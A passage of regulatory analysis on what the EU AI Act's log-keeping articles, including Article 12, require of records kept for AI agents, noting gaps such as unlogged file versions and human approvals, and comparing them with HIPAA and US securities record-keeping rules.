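None of the three articles requires anyone to read logs while the system is running, replay a run, or use a hash chain. They also don't explicitly require companies to keep the full text of messages and tool results. A company might comply with a log that shows the agent opened a policy file but not which version it opened, though it is debatable whether such a log is good enough to identify risks, as Article 12 requires.

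*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that even logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls are not enough when people and AI share the work. It attributes many serious failures to unclear roles, poor delegation or weak oversight. For example, a log might show that an employee approved a payment, but not whether the employee had seen the policy. This is a good reason to record more, but the law's wording doesn't clearly require it. The Commission has to issue guidelines on applying these articles, which may settle the question.

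Some older rules outside the EU, though not written for AI agents, also apply to systems that agents may use. In the United States, the HIPAA Security Rule requires hospitals and health insurers to record activity in systems that hold electronic health information. It also requires them to examine that activity, which the EU's log-keeping articles do not. US securities rules require brokers to keep many of their records either in a form that nobody can alter or with an audit trail from which they can recreate the original.
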